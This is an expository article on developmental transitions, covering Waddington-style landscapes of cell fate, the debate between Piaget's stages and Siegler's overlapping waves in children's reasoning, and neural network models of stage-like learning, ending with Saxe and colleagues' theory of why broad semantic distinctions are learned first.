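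A cell's motion rarely follows a potential exactly. As Casey and colleagues explain, that would require regulation to run symmetrically in both directions between genes, and real regulation doesn't. Consider an activator that switches on its own inhibitor. Let p and q be the amounts by which the activator and the inhibitor differ from their resting levels:

dp/dt = −p − q
dq/dt = p − q

Here p raises q, but q lowers p, so the motion cannot follow the steepest downhill slope of any potential. But p² + q² changes at a rate of −2(p² + q²), so it always falls until the system comes to rest, and the state spirals inward. Such a system is called gradient-like because some quantity always decreases until the system comes to rest, although the motion need not follow that quantity's steepest slope.

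Rand and colleagues build on work that the mathematician Stephen Smale began in the 1960s. Smale's work implies that a very broad class of systems is gradient-like, as long as they contain no repeating cycles or chaos. This covers a cell that settles into one of several types, but not processes that depend on oscillation, such as the formation of a vertebrate's body segments.

Even when a landscape exists, its height alone doesn't determine where a cell will go. The general equation is

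dx/dt = −G⁻¹∇V

where G, the metric, is a matrix that turns and stretches the downhill direction. Sáez, Briscoe and Rand drew a single landscape with three attractors and gave it two different metrics. A cell leaving the same attractor ended up with a different fate in each case, although it moved downhill both times. Plain gradient descent avoids this complication because its G is the identity matrix, which leaves the slope unchanged. A training rule that rescales the slopes brings the complication back, so two such rules can lead from the same point on the same loss landscape to different solutions.

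### Binary choice and binary flip

Rand and colleagues worked out how up to three attractors can be arranged and rearranged by varying at most two control parameters. Besides the fold, they needed the heteroclinic flip. In a flip, the route out of one valley switches to a different destination while every resting state persists. At the moment of switching, the route runs directly from one saddle to another. Thom's classification omits flips because they alter the layout of the whole landscape rather than the neighbourhood of one resting state.

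Folds and flips give a precursor cell two basic ways to take one of two fates. In the binary choice landscape, the precursor's valley lies between the valleys of the two fates, with a saddle on each side. A signal shrinks the middle valley until it merges with one of the saddles. The cells in it then leave in the same direction, except for a few that noise may carry the other way.

In the binary flip landscape, the precursor's valley has a single exit, and the route out leads toward the ridge between the two fates. The signal determines which side of the ridge the route descends. When the route passes close to the ridge, noise sends some cells to each side, so a small change in the signal alters the proportions of the two cell types. This could suit a tissue that needs a steady supply of both.

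### A landscape fitted to stem cells

Sáez, Blassberg and colleagues (2022), in *Statistically derived geometrical landscapes capture principles of decision-making dynamics*, tested these ideas on mouse embryonic stem cells. After two days in a dish, the cells resemble the epiblast, a tissue of the early embryo. If the WNT signalling pathway then stays off, they become anterior neural cells, which belong to the front of the nervous system. If the experimenters switch it on with a chemical called CHIR, the cells become caudal epiblast, the tissue that supplies the growing trunk. These cells later become either posterior neural cells, which form the spinal cord, or mesoderm. Longer exposure to CHIR produces more mesoderm.

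The team exposed cells to 23 combinations and timings of CHIR and a second signal, FGF. They measured marker proteins in individual cells at seven time points and used a clustering algorithm to sort the cells into types, which they treated as attractors. All the cells leaving the epiblast state under a given signal went the same way, which fits a binary choice. Cells leaving the caudal epiblast state split between two fates in proportions that depended on the signal, which fits a binary flip. The team therefore joined the two landscapes at the caudal epiblast valley.

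The model had 20 parameters. Eighteen described how the signals shape the landscape, one set the level of noise, and one set how long cells must be exposed to CHIR for its effect to continue after it is removed. The team added this memory effect because removing CHIR on day 4 gave nearly the same mix of posterior neural cells and mesoderm as leaving it in until day 5.

To fit the parameters, they simulated cells with many trial values and kept the values that roughly reproduced the observed proportions of each cell type. They used 343 measured proportions from seven conditions and held back 196 from four others. In one held-back condition, CHIR was present for only 12 hours. Some cells that had started toward caudal epiblast went back to the epiblast state, and the simulated cells did the same, although the fitting data contained no examples of this.

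Other predictions failed. The team gave cells CHIR for 12 hours and then interrupted it for two three-hour periods. The model predicted that by day 5 about half the cells would be anterior neural and almost none caudal epiblast, but few cells became anterior neural and many remained caudal epiblast. Refitting the model with these data made the caudal epiblast valley more stable. The model also assumed that the effect of CHIR is proportional to its dose. At half the saturating dose, this assumption led to a 40% error in the share of posterior neural cells, so the team replaced the proportional relationship with an S-shaped curve.

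The refitted model did better. No combination of signals removes its anterior neural valley, so it predicted that cells already there would stay even if CHIR and FGF were added later. The cells did stay, although earlier experiments had already suggested they would. In a harder test, the experimenters removed CHIR and blocked FGF, a condition absent from all the fitting data. The model predicted that caudal epiblast cells would become posterior neural while mesoderm cells stayed as they were. Posterior neural cells increased moderately after 24 hours of prior exposure to CHIR and markedly after 36 hours, with less effect on mesoderm.

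This is much stronger evidence than Zeeman had for his model of aggression in dogs. The experimenters set the control parameters themselves, and the model made numerical predictions that could fail. The team revised the model after some predictions failed, so the later tests are better evidence for it than its close fit to the earlier data. The results do not rule out a gene-by-gene model that does as well.

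The fitted landscape also suggests how the trunk grows. The caudal epiblast valley is shallow and close to a fold, so noise carries cells out of it at a roughly constant rate. The embryo can therefore keep producing spinal cord and mesoderm while holding some uncommitted cells in reserve.

### Cells that move while the landscape changes

Thom's analysis assumed that a system stays close to a resting state while its landscape changes. Verd and colleagues object that embryos often change too fast for this. The cusp gives an example in which dx/dt is minus the slope of V and the state starts at x = −1, with a = 3 and b = 2. If b rises to 2.1, the left-hand valley disappears, but the state needs about 2.7 units of time to reach x = 0. If b drops back to 0 before then, the valley reappears and the state returns to −1.73, so the cell's fate does not change even though the fold happened. The stem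 cells that returned to the epiblast state after a short exposure to CHIR behaved in much the same way.

In the fruit fly embryo, some boundaries between regions of gene activity stay in place, and models explain these with attractors. Boundaries farther back keep moving. In the model that Verd and colleagues describe, the nuclei there are still travelling along a valley, so analysing only the valley's end point would miss the movement.

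Attractors and landscapes remain standard in the field. *Decoding cell fate* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2025), a review of experimental and computational methods, describes a change of fate as either a cell's movement between attractors or a reshaping of the landscape. It also notes that methods that measure thousands of genes in a cell typically destroy it, so researchers have to infer the motion from single snapshots of many different cells. *Dynamical systems of fate and form in development* cautions that this inference often assumes a steady state, which may not hold when signals vary over time. Network training doesn't have the snapshot problem, because saving a checkpoint leaves the run intact.

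## Stages or overlapping waves in children's thinking

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget (1896–1980) described mental development as a series of stages, each with its own organization and separated from the next by a marked transition. Willingham explains that, on this view, a child's thinking stays fairly stable for a time and then shifts to a different way of understanding the world. According to *Beyond Structure and Change* (Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues, 2026), Piaget also held that all children pass through the stages in the same order and that each stage incorporates the one before.

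Piaget trained as a zoologist and drew on epigenesis, the idea in embryology that an embryo's parts form step by step rather than existing in miniature from the start. He argued that children likewise construct their concepts, instead of being born with them or copying them from the world. This construction begins when two ways of approaching a problem conflict, which unsettles the child until a new understanding resolves it. In *Biologie et connaissance* (1967), he also applied Waddington's terms chreode and homeorhesis to the growth of knowledge.

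Psychologists still lacked criteria for distinguishing a transition between stages from fast but gradual improvement. Van der Maas and Molenaar (1995), in *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development*, consider this lack an important reason why researchers lost interest in Piaget's theory. They tried to derive the criteria from catastrophe theory.

### Conservation and the balance scale

In the conservation task, a child sees two identical glasses holding the same amount of liquid. The experimenter pours the liquid from one into a glass of a different width and asks whether the amounts are still equal. A conserver knows that pouring leaves the amount unchanged. A nonconserver consistently picks the glass with the higher level, and so scores worse than a child who guesses. Very young children score at chance, four- to six-year-olds score below chance, and older children score above it.

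The balance-scale task also comes from Piaget's work. A child sees weights on the two arms of a scale that cannot yet move, and predicts which side will go down. In 1976 the psychologist Robert Siegler proposed that children use one of four rules:

- Rule I compares only the number of weights.
- Rule II does the same, but compares distances from the pivot if the weights are equal.
- Rule III always considers both, but the child guesses or muddles through when they conflict.
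- Rule IV multiplies weight by distance on each side and compares the products, called torques.

| Left side | Right side | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weights at distance 2 | 2 weights at distance 2 | Left | Left | Left | Left |
| 2 weights at distance 3 | 2 weights at distance 1 | Balance | Left | Left | Left |
| 3 weights at distance 2 | 2 weights at distance 4 | Left | Left | Guess | Right |
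| 4 weights at distance 2 | 2 weights at distance 3 | Left | Left | Guess | Left |

A child who advances from Rule II to Rule III does worse on the last problem, because the simpler rule happens to give the right answer.

Siegler used an arbitrary cut-off to decide which rule a child was following. *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis* (1997) replaced it with a statistical test of how many distinct groups of children are needed to fit the data. Studies of this kind commonly find five or six groups, according to *Inquiry-Based Learning and Conceptual Change in Balance Beam Understanding*. The groups include children who use Rules I, II and IV, but often none who use Rule III.

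Children are also more likely to follow an advanced rule when the two torques differ greatly. The size of the difference should not affect a child who strictly follows a rule. Schapiro and McClelland, in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*, see the effect in published data for differences of every size, but defenders of rule-based accounts argue that it occurs only at the extremes.

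### A cusp model of conservation

Van der Maas and Molenaar applied the cusp equation to conservation, with the child's score as the state variable. The control parameters are cognitive capacity and perceptual misleadingness, which is how strongly the look of the glasses suggests the wrong answer. They have opposite effects on the score, as fear and rage do on a dog's behavior in Zeeman's model.

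A child guesses when misleadingness and capacity are both low. High misleadingness with low capacity produces a nonconserver, and the reverse produces a conserver. When both are high, the landscape has two valleys, so the child may settle on either answer. Van der Maas and Molenaar define the transition as the time a child spends in this two-valley region.

An ordinary growth curve, however steep, gives one expected score for each combination of ability and difficulty. The cusp can give two. Catastrophe theory therefore predicts eight observable signs of a true discontinuity, known as catastrophe flags:

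| Flag | What it would look like in children |
|---|---|
| Sudden jump | A child's score leaps from low to high |
| Bimodality | Scores cluster around a low value and a high value |
| Inaccessibility | Few or no scores fall between the clusters |
| Hysteresis | A child changes answer at one point as a misleading cue grows, and changes back at another as it shrinks |
| Divergence | Two children who start almost alike and change in the same way end up in different clusters |
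| Anomalous variance | Answers vary more and unusual strategies appear |
| Divergence of linear response | A small disturbance causes large swings |
| Critical slowing down | Answers take longer to settle after a disturbance |

Steep continuous growth can also produce an apparent jump and two clusters of scores, so van der Maas and Molenaar treat these flags as necessary but not sufficient. The stronger test, for hysteresis, depends on which control parameters are chosen, and they admit they had not fully justified their choice.

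### The search for jumps and hysteresis

Van der Maas and Molenaar gave 101 children aged 6 to 10 a conservation test in up to 11 sessions over seven months, using a computer in each of four classes at one school. Thirty-one children used both nonconserver and conserver strategies, and 24 of them improved sharply, typically between consecutive sessions, which were up to three weeks apart.

When the researchers lined up these records at the moment of improvement, a single step plus a straight-line trend explained 88% of the variation in scores, and the trend did not contribute significantly. This is weaker evidence of a jump than it sounds, because the researchers had selected these children for their sharp improvement and then aligned the records on it. Three weeks is also long enough for learning that was gradual but fast. The best evidence of a jump comes from one child who switched from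 consistently giving nonconserver answers to consistently giving conserver answers during a pause of about 30 seconds.

Children in transition sometimes answered "equal" to every problem, even when the amounts differed. They accounted for 15 of the 27 times this happened, and seven of them did it just before they began to conserve. Van der Maas and Molenaar suggest that these children had discovered that pouring preserves equality and applied this too widely. Measures of inconsistent answers and of alternation between strategies did not distinguish the children in transition from the others.

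To test for hysteresis, the experimenters showed 65 children a clay ball, rolled it into a sausage 10, 20, 40 and then 80 cm long, and shortened it again in the same steps. At each length, the child judged whether it weighed the same as another ball. Forty-three children answered correctly throughout. In eleven response records, the child either changed answer once and kept the new one, or changed answer and later changed back.

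If children's answers show hysteresis, a child who first says the ball is heavier when the sausage reaches 80 cm should still say so when it shrinks to 40 cm. Only two of the eleven records show such a delay. In five, the child returned to the earlier answer too soon, the opposite of what the cusp model predicts. Van der Maas and Molenaar describe the results as inconclusive but promising, though these counts give little reason to call them promising.

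Jansen and van der Maas (2001), in *Evidence for the Phase transition from rule I to rule II*, ran a larger test with the balance scale. They gave 314 children aged 6 to 10 a paper-and-pencil version. In one part, both sides always had equal weights, while the difference in distance rose and then fell over nine problems. A larger difference makes distance harder to overlook, so it might tip a child who is close to adopting Rule II. Schapiro and McClelland give the full breakdown of the answers:

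| Pattern of answers | Children |
|---|---|
| Rule I throughout | 100 |
| Rule II throughout | 102 |
| Sudden jump: became correct and stayed correct | 26 |
| Hysteresis: became correct, then reverted at a smaller difference | 7 |
| Maxwell pattern: became correct, then reverted at the same difference | 11 |
| None of these | 50 |
| Missing answers | 18 |

A child with graded sensitivity to distance would produce the Maxwell pattern by noticing large differences and missing small ones. This pattern was more common than hysteresis. In a control series, the distances stayed the same and only the weights' shade of grey changed. Nine children still showed a sudden jump, so a growing difference in distance probably did not cause all of the 26 jumps. No child showed hysteresis in the control series, which makes the seven cases more persuasive, though they are only 2% of the sample.

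Scores on a separate set of problems were bimodal. Children using Rule I should score 1 on this set, and children using Rule II should score 4. Before the nine-problem series, 52% of the children scored 1 and 24% scored 4, while only 13% scored 2 or 3. The cusp model predicted divergence, a sharper split in scores with five weights on each side than with one, but the two distributions did not differ significantly.

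Jansen and van der Maas concluded that four out of five flags strongly support a discontinuity. Schapiro and McClelland disagree, and built a neural network that changes gradually yet shows the same flags. They also point out that, of the children who scored 1 before the series and higher after it, 57% ended at 2 or 3. A complete switch to Rule II would have taken these children to 4.

### How averaging hid a mixture of strategies

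Siegler came to doubt that a child uses only one strategy at a time. Researchers had long believed that first and second graders add by counting up from the larger number, so that for 3 + 6 a child thinks "6, 7, 8, 9". This is called the min strategy because the child counts up by the smaller (minimum) number. If children use it, their solution times should rise in a straight line with the smaller number. Studies in Europe and North America had repeatedly found this pattern.

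*Transitions in Strategy Choices* (Siegler, 1988) describes a 1987 study that combined solution times with children's own reports of how they had solved each problem. Averaged over all trials, the times again fitted the min model. But the children reported five strategies, including counting from one and recalling the answer, and most children used at least three. They reported the min strategy on only 36% of trials. The min model explained 86% of the variation in solution times on those trials, but less than 40% on trials with each of the other strategies.

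A hypothetical example shows how an average can mislead in this way. Suppose that recalling an answer always takes 2 seconds, and that the min strategy takes 2 seconds plus 1 second per count. If children use each strategy on half the trials, the average time is 2 seconds plus half a second times the smaller number. The average therefore rises in a straight line, as the min model predicts, even though children don't count on half the trials.

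Psychologists often describe how people speed up with practice using a single mathematical curve, a power law. In a related finding, Rickard (1997) reported in *Bending the Power Law* that this curve did not fit his experimental data as a whole but did fit the data within each strategy.

Averaging can also hide jumps. If ten children each go from 0 to 10 correct answers in a different month, the group's average rises by 1 a month, even though no child improved gradually. Researchers who average a network's loss over many examples or seeds risk both mistakes.

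### Overlapping waves

In Siegler's account, called overlapping waves, several strategies coexist and their frequencies rise and fall. A computer simulation that Siegler and colleagues developed shows how this could happen. It chooses among strategies by chance:

probability of a strategy = its strength ÷ total strength of all strategies

If counting from one has a strength of 6, the min strategy 3 and recall 1, the simulation uses them on 60%, 30% and 10% of trials. A strategy's strength depends on how fast and accurate it has been, on that problem and in general. A new strategy gets a temporary bonus, without which the simulation would rarely use it.

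The advantage of a strategy varies from problem to problem. The min strategy reduces the number of counts from ten to one for 9 + 1, but only from ten to five for 5 + 5. Young children also find it harder to count on from 5 than from 1, so they keep counting from one for longer on 5 + 5. Each correct answer they reach by counting strengthens the link between the problem and its solution, until they can recall the answer without counting.

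A child who currently uses three strategies does not fit Waddington's picture of a ball in a single valley, unless the landscape describes the probabilities of using each strategy.

Psychologists use the microgenetic method to observe such changes. Siegler and Crowley (1991) describe its three features in *The microgenetic method*. Researchers observe individual children throughout a period of change, observe them often relative to the speed of the change, and analyse their behavior trial by trial to work out what produced the change.

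Siegler and Eric Jenkins used this method with four- and five-year-olds who did not yet know the min strategy. They gave each child seven addition problems a day for about 30 sessions. Seven of the nine children discovered the strategy, some within five sessions and others only after 25. Some said they had counted from one when the experimenters had heard them start from the larger number, so the video recordings were an important check on the children's reports.

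The experimenters then introduced problems such as 24 + 3, which are tedious to solve by counting from one. Within two sessions, the share of counting trials on which children used the min strategy rose from 15% to 65%. The wave for a strategy can therefore rise steeply when the problems change.

Siegler counted about 50 microgenetic studies in the decade before Science News' *Learning in Waves* appeared. They consistently found that learning is usually gradual and that children often go back to older strategies after discovering better ones. Critics object that the method blurs the difference between development and learning. Lancaster University's *Microgenetic method* also addresses the concern that intensive testing might produce a different kind of change from the one seen over longer periods, and concludes that the two appear comparable apart from their speed.

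### Statistical tests of the waves

Later researchers turned Siegler's sketch of overlapping waves into a model they could fit to data. *Microgenetic patterns of children's multiplication learning* (2012) followed 98 children through eight weekly tests and found that their changing choices of strategy fitted overlapping waves. Children with better working memory tended to use more mature strategies and make fewer errors.

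De Bordes, Boom and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling children's Gear task strategy use with the Dynamic Overlapping Waves Model*, analysed how 66 children with an average age of 11 predicted which way the last gear in a chain would turn. The children could trace the motion from gear to gear, label the gears alternately left and right, skip every other gear, or use the rule that the first and last gears turn in opposite directions if the number of gears is even. The model places each child on a single continuous scale of progress, where each position gives a probability for every strategy. The strategies fell into the expected order, from tracing to the even-number rule, and later ones were faster and more accurate. Children still moved backward at times and occasionally skipped a strategy.

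These studies show that overlapping waves can describe the data, but they do not rule out a cusp. The gear model also suits only strategies that researchers can put in developmental order.

There is now direct evidence of such an order for addition. Krenger, Bagnoud and Thevenot (2026), in *The Evolution of Finger Counting Strategies in Addition*, followed 207 Swiss children from age 4½ to 7½. Children typically began by showing both numbers on their fingers and counting them all, and ended by keeping one number in mind and counting on from it. In between, many counted out both numbers in one continuous sequence, a strategy associated with poor performance. Like the children who answered "equal" to every conservation problem, they seem to have grasped something new before they could use it well.

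### Where the two accounts differ

The cusp model can explain why conservation scores cluster below and above chance, with few in between, and why a few children showed hysteresis. Overlapping waves explain why a child uses several strategies for months and returns to old ones. Neither a sudden jump nor a return to an old strategy distinguishes the two accounts, because Siegler's account sets no limit on how steeply a wave can rise, and the cusp model allows a child in the two-valley region to switch back and forth.

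Hysteresis could distinguish the stage and waves accounts, because the basic waves account does not predict it, but there is little evidence for it in children. The cusp model allows at most two stable answers, so it does not fit addition, where Siegler found five strategies. *Modeling developmental transitions on the balance scale task* (2003) makes a more modest case for stages, describing them as periods of fairly stable, rule-like behavior on reasoning tasks that alternate with short transitions.

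Even a proven jump in conservation would not establish stages in Piaget's broader sense, because conservation is one task and his stages describe the child's thinking as a whole. Demetriou and colleagues tested 425 people aged about 4 to 17 on attention, memory and reasoning. They concluded that these abilities have separate, overlapping periods of rapid growth and consolidation, with no common timetable. Because they tested each person only twice, a year apart, the study is better evidence of whether abilities change together than of how abruptly any of them changes.

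## Neural networks as models of stage transitions, 1989 to 2019

Psychologists can record every parameter of a neural network as its behavior changes, but they cannot see what changes inside a child who begins to solve a new kind of problem. They can therefore use networks to check whether stage-like behavior needs a sudden underlying change. James McClelland (1989), in *Parallel distributed processing*, proposed that several features of cognitive development might result from gradual learning in networks with more than one layer. McClelland and Jenkins (1991), in *Nature, Nurture, and Connections*, describe a learning principle in which each parameter changes according to how much the change would narrow the gap between what the learner expects and what happens. Gradient descent follows this principle, which they liken to accommodation, Piaget's term for the adjustment of mental structures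 that fail to fit experience.

### McClelland's balance-scale network

McClelland's network predicts which side of a balance scale will go down. It has 20 input units. For each side of the scale, five units represent the number of weights, from 1 to 5, and five represent their distance from the center, from 1 to 5. To present a problem, the experimenter sets four units to 1 and the rest to 0. This coding doesn't show that 4 is more than 3, so the network has to learn the order.

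The ten units for weight connect to two hidden units, and the ten units for distance connect to two others. The network therefore processes weight and distance separately before combining them. All four hidden units connect to two output units, one for each side of the scale. Every hidden and output unit adds up its inputs, each multiplied by the strength of its connection, and converts the total z into a number between 0 and 1:

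output = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

The experimenter counts the answer as "left side down" if the left output unit's activation is above 2/3, "right side down" if it is below 1/3, and "balance" if it is in between.

The training set contains all 625 possible problems, plus nine extra copies of each of the 125 problems in which the two distances are equal. Weight alone gives the right answer on at least 1,250 of the 1,750 training problems, or 71%. McClelland added the copies on the grounds that children often lift different numbers of objects but seldom place objects at different distances from a pivot. Schapiro and McClelland acknowledge that this may not be why children notice weight first, since distance is also a more complicated relationship that depends on the position of the pivot.

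The choice of training data affects what the model can explain. In *Modeling Cognitive Development on Balance Scale Phenomena*, Shultz, Mareschal and Schmidt (1994) trained a different kind of network without a similar bias, and it skipped the first two of Siegler's four rules. The order in which McClelland's network uses weight and distance is therefore largely an assumption of the model, though how abruptly it passes from one rule to the next is a result.

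### How small changes produce rule-like answers

A simplified version of the network, without hidden units, shows how gradual learning can look like a change of rule. If the weights on the two sides are equal and those on the left are farther out by a distance D, the left output unit receives a total input of kD, where k is the network's sensitivity to distance. The correct answer, "left side down", requires an output above 2/3, so kD must exceed about 0.69.

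| k | D = 1 | D = 2 | D = 3 | D = 4 | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.60 | Always "balance", as in Rule I |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.77 | Correct for D = 3 and 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.88 | Correct except for D = 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.96 | Always correct, as in Rule II |

With k at 0.1, the network is already slightly sensitive to distance, but its answers don't show it. With k at 0.8, it can still go by weight when weight and distance conflict, as Rule II requires. For example, if each extra weight counts for 4, one extra weight on the right outweighs a distance advantage of 4 on the left, which counts for 3.2.

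In the full network, sensitivity to distance depends on two layers of connections, one into the hidden units and one out of them. The weights in both layers start small, so sensitivity grows slowly at first and then faster, as the product did in the two-parameter network described earlier. The network's answers can therefore follow Rule I for a long time, pass quickly through the mixed patterns in the middle rows, and settle into Rule II.

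### Testing for catastrophe flags

Van der Maas and Molenaar's catastrophe flags made it possible to test whether such a network goes through a stage transition. Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996), in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, replicated McClelland's simulations and applied tests based on catastrophe theory. They found no evidence of stage transitions and concluded that such networks cannot reproduce the discontinuities that the same kind of analysis had detected in children.

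They also tested networks on discrimination shifts, in which a learner learns one way of sorting objects and the experimenter then changes which answers are correct. The networks behaved as if they had learned links between particular inputs and answers rather than a general rule.

Schapiro and McClelland ran McClelland's network on the balance-scale test that Jansen and van der Maas had given to 314 children. They trained ten networks and tested each after every pass through the training data from the 5th to the 60th, which gave 560 test sessions, each standing for one child. Scores clustered around the values expected for Rule I and Rule II, as the children's had, so the network showed bimodality, but it showed no hysteresis or sudden jumps.

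These two absences follow from how the test worked. The experimenters froze the connections during each session, and the network contained no randomness, so it gave the same answer to the same problem whether the difference in distance was rising or falling. Hysteresis requires memory of earlier problems, and this network had none during the test. The result shows that the model lacked something children have, but it is weak evidence about whether the model's learning between sessions was continuous.

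Schapiro and McClelland then added random noise to each unit's input during testing. They also added an adjustable level of attention, with one multiplier on the input to the hidden units for weight and another on the input to those for distance. After each answer, the network adjusted both multipliers to make its output more definite, without feedback on whether the answer was right. For example, outputs of 0.83 and 0.21 count as "left side down", so the adjustment pushed them toward 1 and 0.

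In the simplified example, a network with k = 0.3 first answers correctly when D reaches 3. If attention then raises k to 0.36, it still answers correctly when D falls back to 2, because 2 × 0.36 = 0.72. It goes back to answering "balance" only at D = 1, which is hysteresis. A larger increase in k would keep it correct to the end, which would count as a sudden jump on the test.

Thirty networks with these additions gave 1,680 sessions:

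| Pattern | Children | Original network | Network with noise and attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hysteresis | 2.2% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Sudden jump | 8.3% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Maxwell pattern | 3.5% | 16.3% | 5.5% |

Schapiro and McClelland conclude that gradual change can produce the flags that Jansen and van der Maas had taken as evidence of a discontinuity. This weakens the case for inferring stages from flags, even if children's attention does not work as it does in the model.

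The rates match closely, but the jumps differ in size. Of the networks' 87 sudden jumps, 82 happened when the difference in distance was only 2, where a slight rise in sensitivity is enough to cause one. Only 13 of the 26 children who jumped did so there, and 11 jumped at a difference of 4 or 5. The networks never jumped at 4, and the experimenters could not test them at 5. Among those who scored at the Rule I level before the series, 13% of the children but only about 1% of the network sessions scored at the Rule II level afterwards. Adding more noise did not produce more of these complete switches. Schapiro and McClelland accept that some children may change abruptly or use explicit rules.

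The two additions also came after the children's results were known. Schapiro and McClelland first let the network change its connections during the test, which produced hysteresis and sudden jumps but made later scores worse. They chose attention instead because it fitted the children's results better. The match therefore shows that a gradual account is possible, but is weaker evidence that it is correct.

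A defender of the cusp model could also object that self-reinforcing attention might create two stable states during the test. The network would then contain a small discontinuity, even though its connections had formed gradually. Schapiro and McClelland argue for continuity on the grounds that most changes are small, but this does not establish how many stable states the system has.

Rule-based models can produce the same patterns. In the 2003 simulation of the balance-scale task, the model either retrieves the idea of distance or does not, and each retrieval makes the next one easier. Depending on its settings, the model produces hysteresis, sudden jumps or the Maxwell pattern. Schapiro and McClelland point out that nobody had checked whether any single version matched the children's rates.

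### Networks that grow new units

Another proposal was that a network with a fixed structure is the wrong kind of model. Shultz and colleagues used cascade-correlation, which adds hidden units during training. Their networks began with inputs connected directly to outputs. When the error stopped falling, the method froze these connections and trained a group of candidate units so that their activity rose and fell with the remaining error as closely as possible. It then installed the best candidate, permanently fixed its incoming connections, and resumed training the connections to the outputs. Because the new unit was active when the error was large, the outputs could use its signal to cancel the error.

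On this account, adding a unit is a qualitative change and adjusting connections is a quantitative one. Shultz and colleagues trained 16 networks, and 11 passed through all four of Siegler's rules in order. The networks lacked the separate channels for weight and distance that McClelland had built into his, but their training still had a 90% bias toward problems with equal distances. Problems with a larger difference in torque were also easier for the networks, as they are for children.

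The 16 networks added 24 hidden units. Thirteen of these came with a quick advance to the next rule: five to Rule IV, seven to Rule III and one to Rule II. The networks therefore seldom added a unit when they moved from Rule I to Rule II, the transition for which Jansen and van der Maas had reported the flags in children.

Quinlan, van der Maas and colleagues (2007), in *Re-thinking stages of cognitive development*, repeated and extended the simulations. They grouped the networks' answers using latent class analysis, the kind of statistical test that researchers had used on children. The networks acquired some of the rules people use, but also others that nobody had seen in people, and they appeared unable to master torque. This conflicts with the earlier report partly because Shultz and colleagues credited a network with Rule IV if it solved at least 20 of 24 test problems, which is possible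 without computing torque exactly.

A philosophical dispute made network growth seem important. In 1980 Jerry Fodor argued that learning means testing hypotheses, so a learner can acquire only concepts it can already build from innate ones. Mareschal and Shultz (1996), in *Generative connectionist networks and constructivist cognitive development*, argue that a network that builds its own architecture escapes this objection. Raijmakers and Molenaar (2004), in *Modeling developmental transitions in adaptive resonance theory*, disagree, because Fodor had allowed that maturation could add new resources, and a new hidden unit is such a resource.

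Raijmakers and Molenaar propose a bifurcation instead. They simulated a layer of units that excite and inhibit one another, and varied how far the inhibitory connections reached. At certain values the pattern of activity crossed a fold, where a gradual change in the connections abruptly changed how many units were active together. When only one unit is active, each category has its own unit, but when several are active, the network can spread a category across them. This is a true discontinuity with a known control parameter, and it needs no new units. But they used only a few artificial input patterns, so the simulation does not show that children's reasoning changes this way.

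### From broad categories to fine ones

Children's knowledge of kinds of things also develops in a typical order. McClelland and Jenkins describe a 1979 study by the psychologist Frank Keil, who asked children which statements made sense, whether or not they were true. Some young children accepted "The rock is asleep" but not "The rock is an hour long". They applied words for living things too widely, but only to nearby categories, and their distinctions became finer with age.

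In *Précis of Semantic Cognition*, Rogers and McClelland (2007) summarize their book about neural networks that learn semantic knowledge. One of these networks learned to produce the properties of various plants and animals. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019) report that its hidden units first distinguished plants from animals, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual species. Nobody had given the network these categories. Saxe and colleagues set out to derive this order mathematically, using a simpler network.

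Their network has one hidden layer and is linear, meaning that each unit passes on the sum of its inputs without the S-shaped conversion. A mode is a pattern across the items paired with the corresponding pattern of properties, and its strength s measures how much of the relation between items and properties it accounts for. The modes come from a method called singular value decomposition.

A small dataset from Saxe and colleagues' *Supplementary Information* illustrates this. It has four items, which can stand for a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four share one property, the two animals share another, the two plants share a third, and each item has one of its own. To find the strength of the animal–plant mode, one assigns 1 to each animal and −1 to each plant, then, for each property, adds the values of the items that have it. The sums are 0 for the property all four share, 2 for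 the animals' shared property, −2 for the plants' shared property, and 1, 1, −1 and −1 for the individual properties. The strength is the length of the vector of sums, √12, divided by the length of the vector of assigned values, √4, which is about 1.73.

The same calculation gives 2.65 for the mode that treats all four items alike and 1 for each of the two finer distinctions (canary versus salmon and oak versus rose). These values omit a common constant factor. Broad distinctions are stronger because more items and properties contribute to them.

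### Why stronger modes come first

If the inputs for different items are uncorrelated and the starting connections are small, each mode behaves almost like a separate copy of the two-parameter network. Let a be the mode's strength in the first layer of connections and b its strength in the second. With very small steps, gradient descent gives

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)
τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where τ sets the time scale and is larger when the learning rate is smaller. The network's output depends on the product m = ab, which changes according to

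τ dm/dt = (a² + b²)(s − m)

From a small start, a and b stay roughly equal, so a² + b² is about 2m:

τ dm/dt = 2m(s − m)

Solving this equation with a starting value of m₀ gives an S-shaped curve:

m(t) = s ÷ [1 + (s/m₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ)]

The mode is half learned when m = s/2. At that moment the second term in the brackets equals 1, so

half-rise time = (τ/2s) × ln(s/m₀ − 1)

Take two modes with strengths of 4 and 1, both starting at m₀ = 0.001, and let τ = 1. The stronger mode reaches half its final value at ln(3,999)/8 = 1.04, and the weaker one at ln(999)/2 = 3.45. When the stronger mode is half learned, the weaker one has reached less than 1% of its final value. The table gives the loss that remains from the two modes, ½(4 − m)² for the first plus ½(1 − m)² for the second:

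| Time | Mode with s = 4 | Mode with s = 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 8.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.054 | 0.003 | 8.28 |
| 1 | 1.708 | 0.007 | 3.12 |
| 1.5 | 3.904 | 0.020 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 3.998 | 0.052 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 4.000 | 0.288 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4.000 | 0.749 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 4.000 | 0.957 | 0.001 |

The loss falls sharply around time 1, hardly changes between 1.5 and 2, and then falls again.

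The theory also explains some temporary errors. Suppose that only the canary can fly. Once the network has learned the two broadest modes but not the difference between canary and salmon, its output for "can fly" is 0.5 for both animals and 0 for both plants. The salmon's value rises from near zero to 0.5, then falls back when the network learns the finer mode that separates the two animals. Saxe and colleagues relate such errors to the false beliefs that children hold during periods when their knowledge seems to change little.

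### Plateaus without a discontinuity

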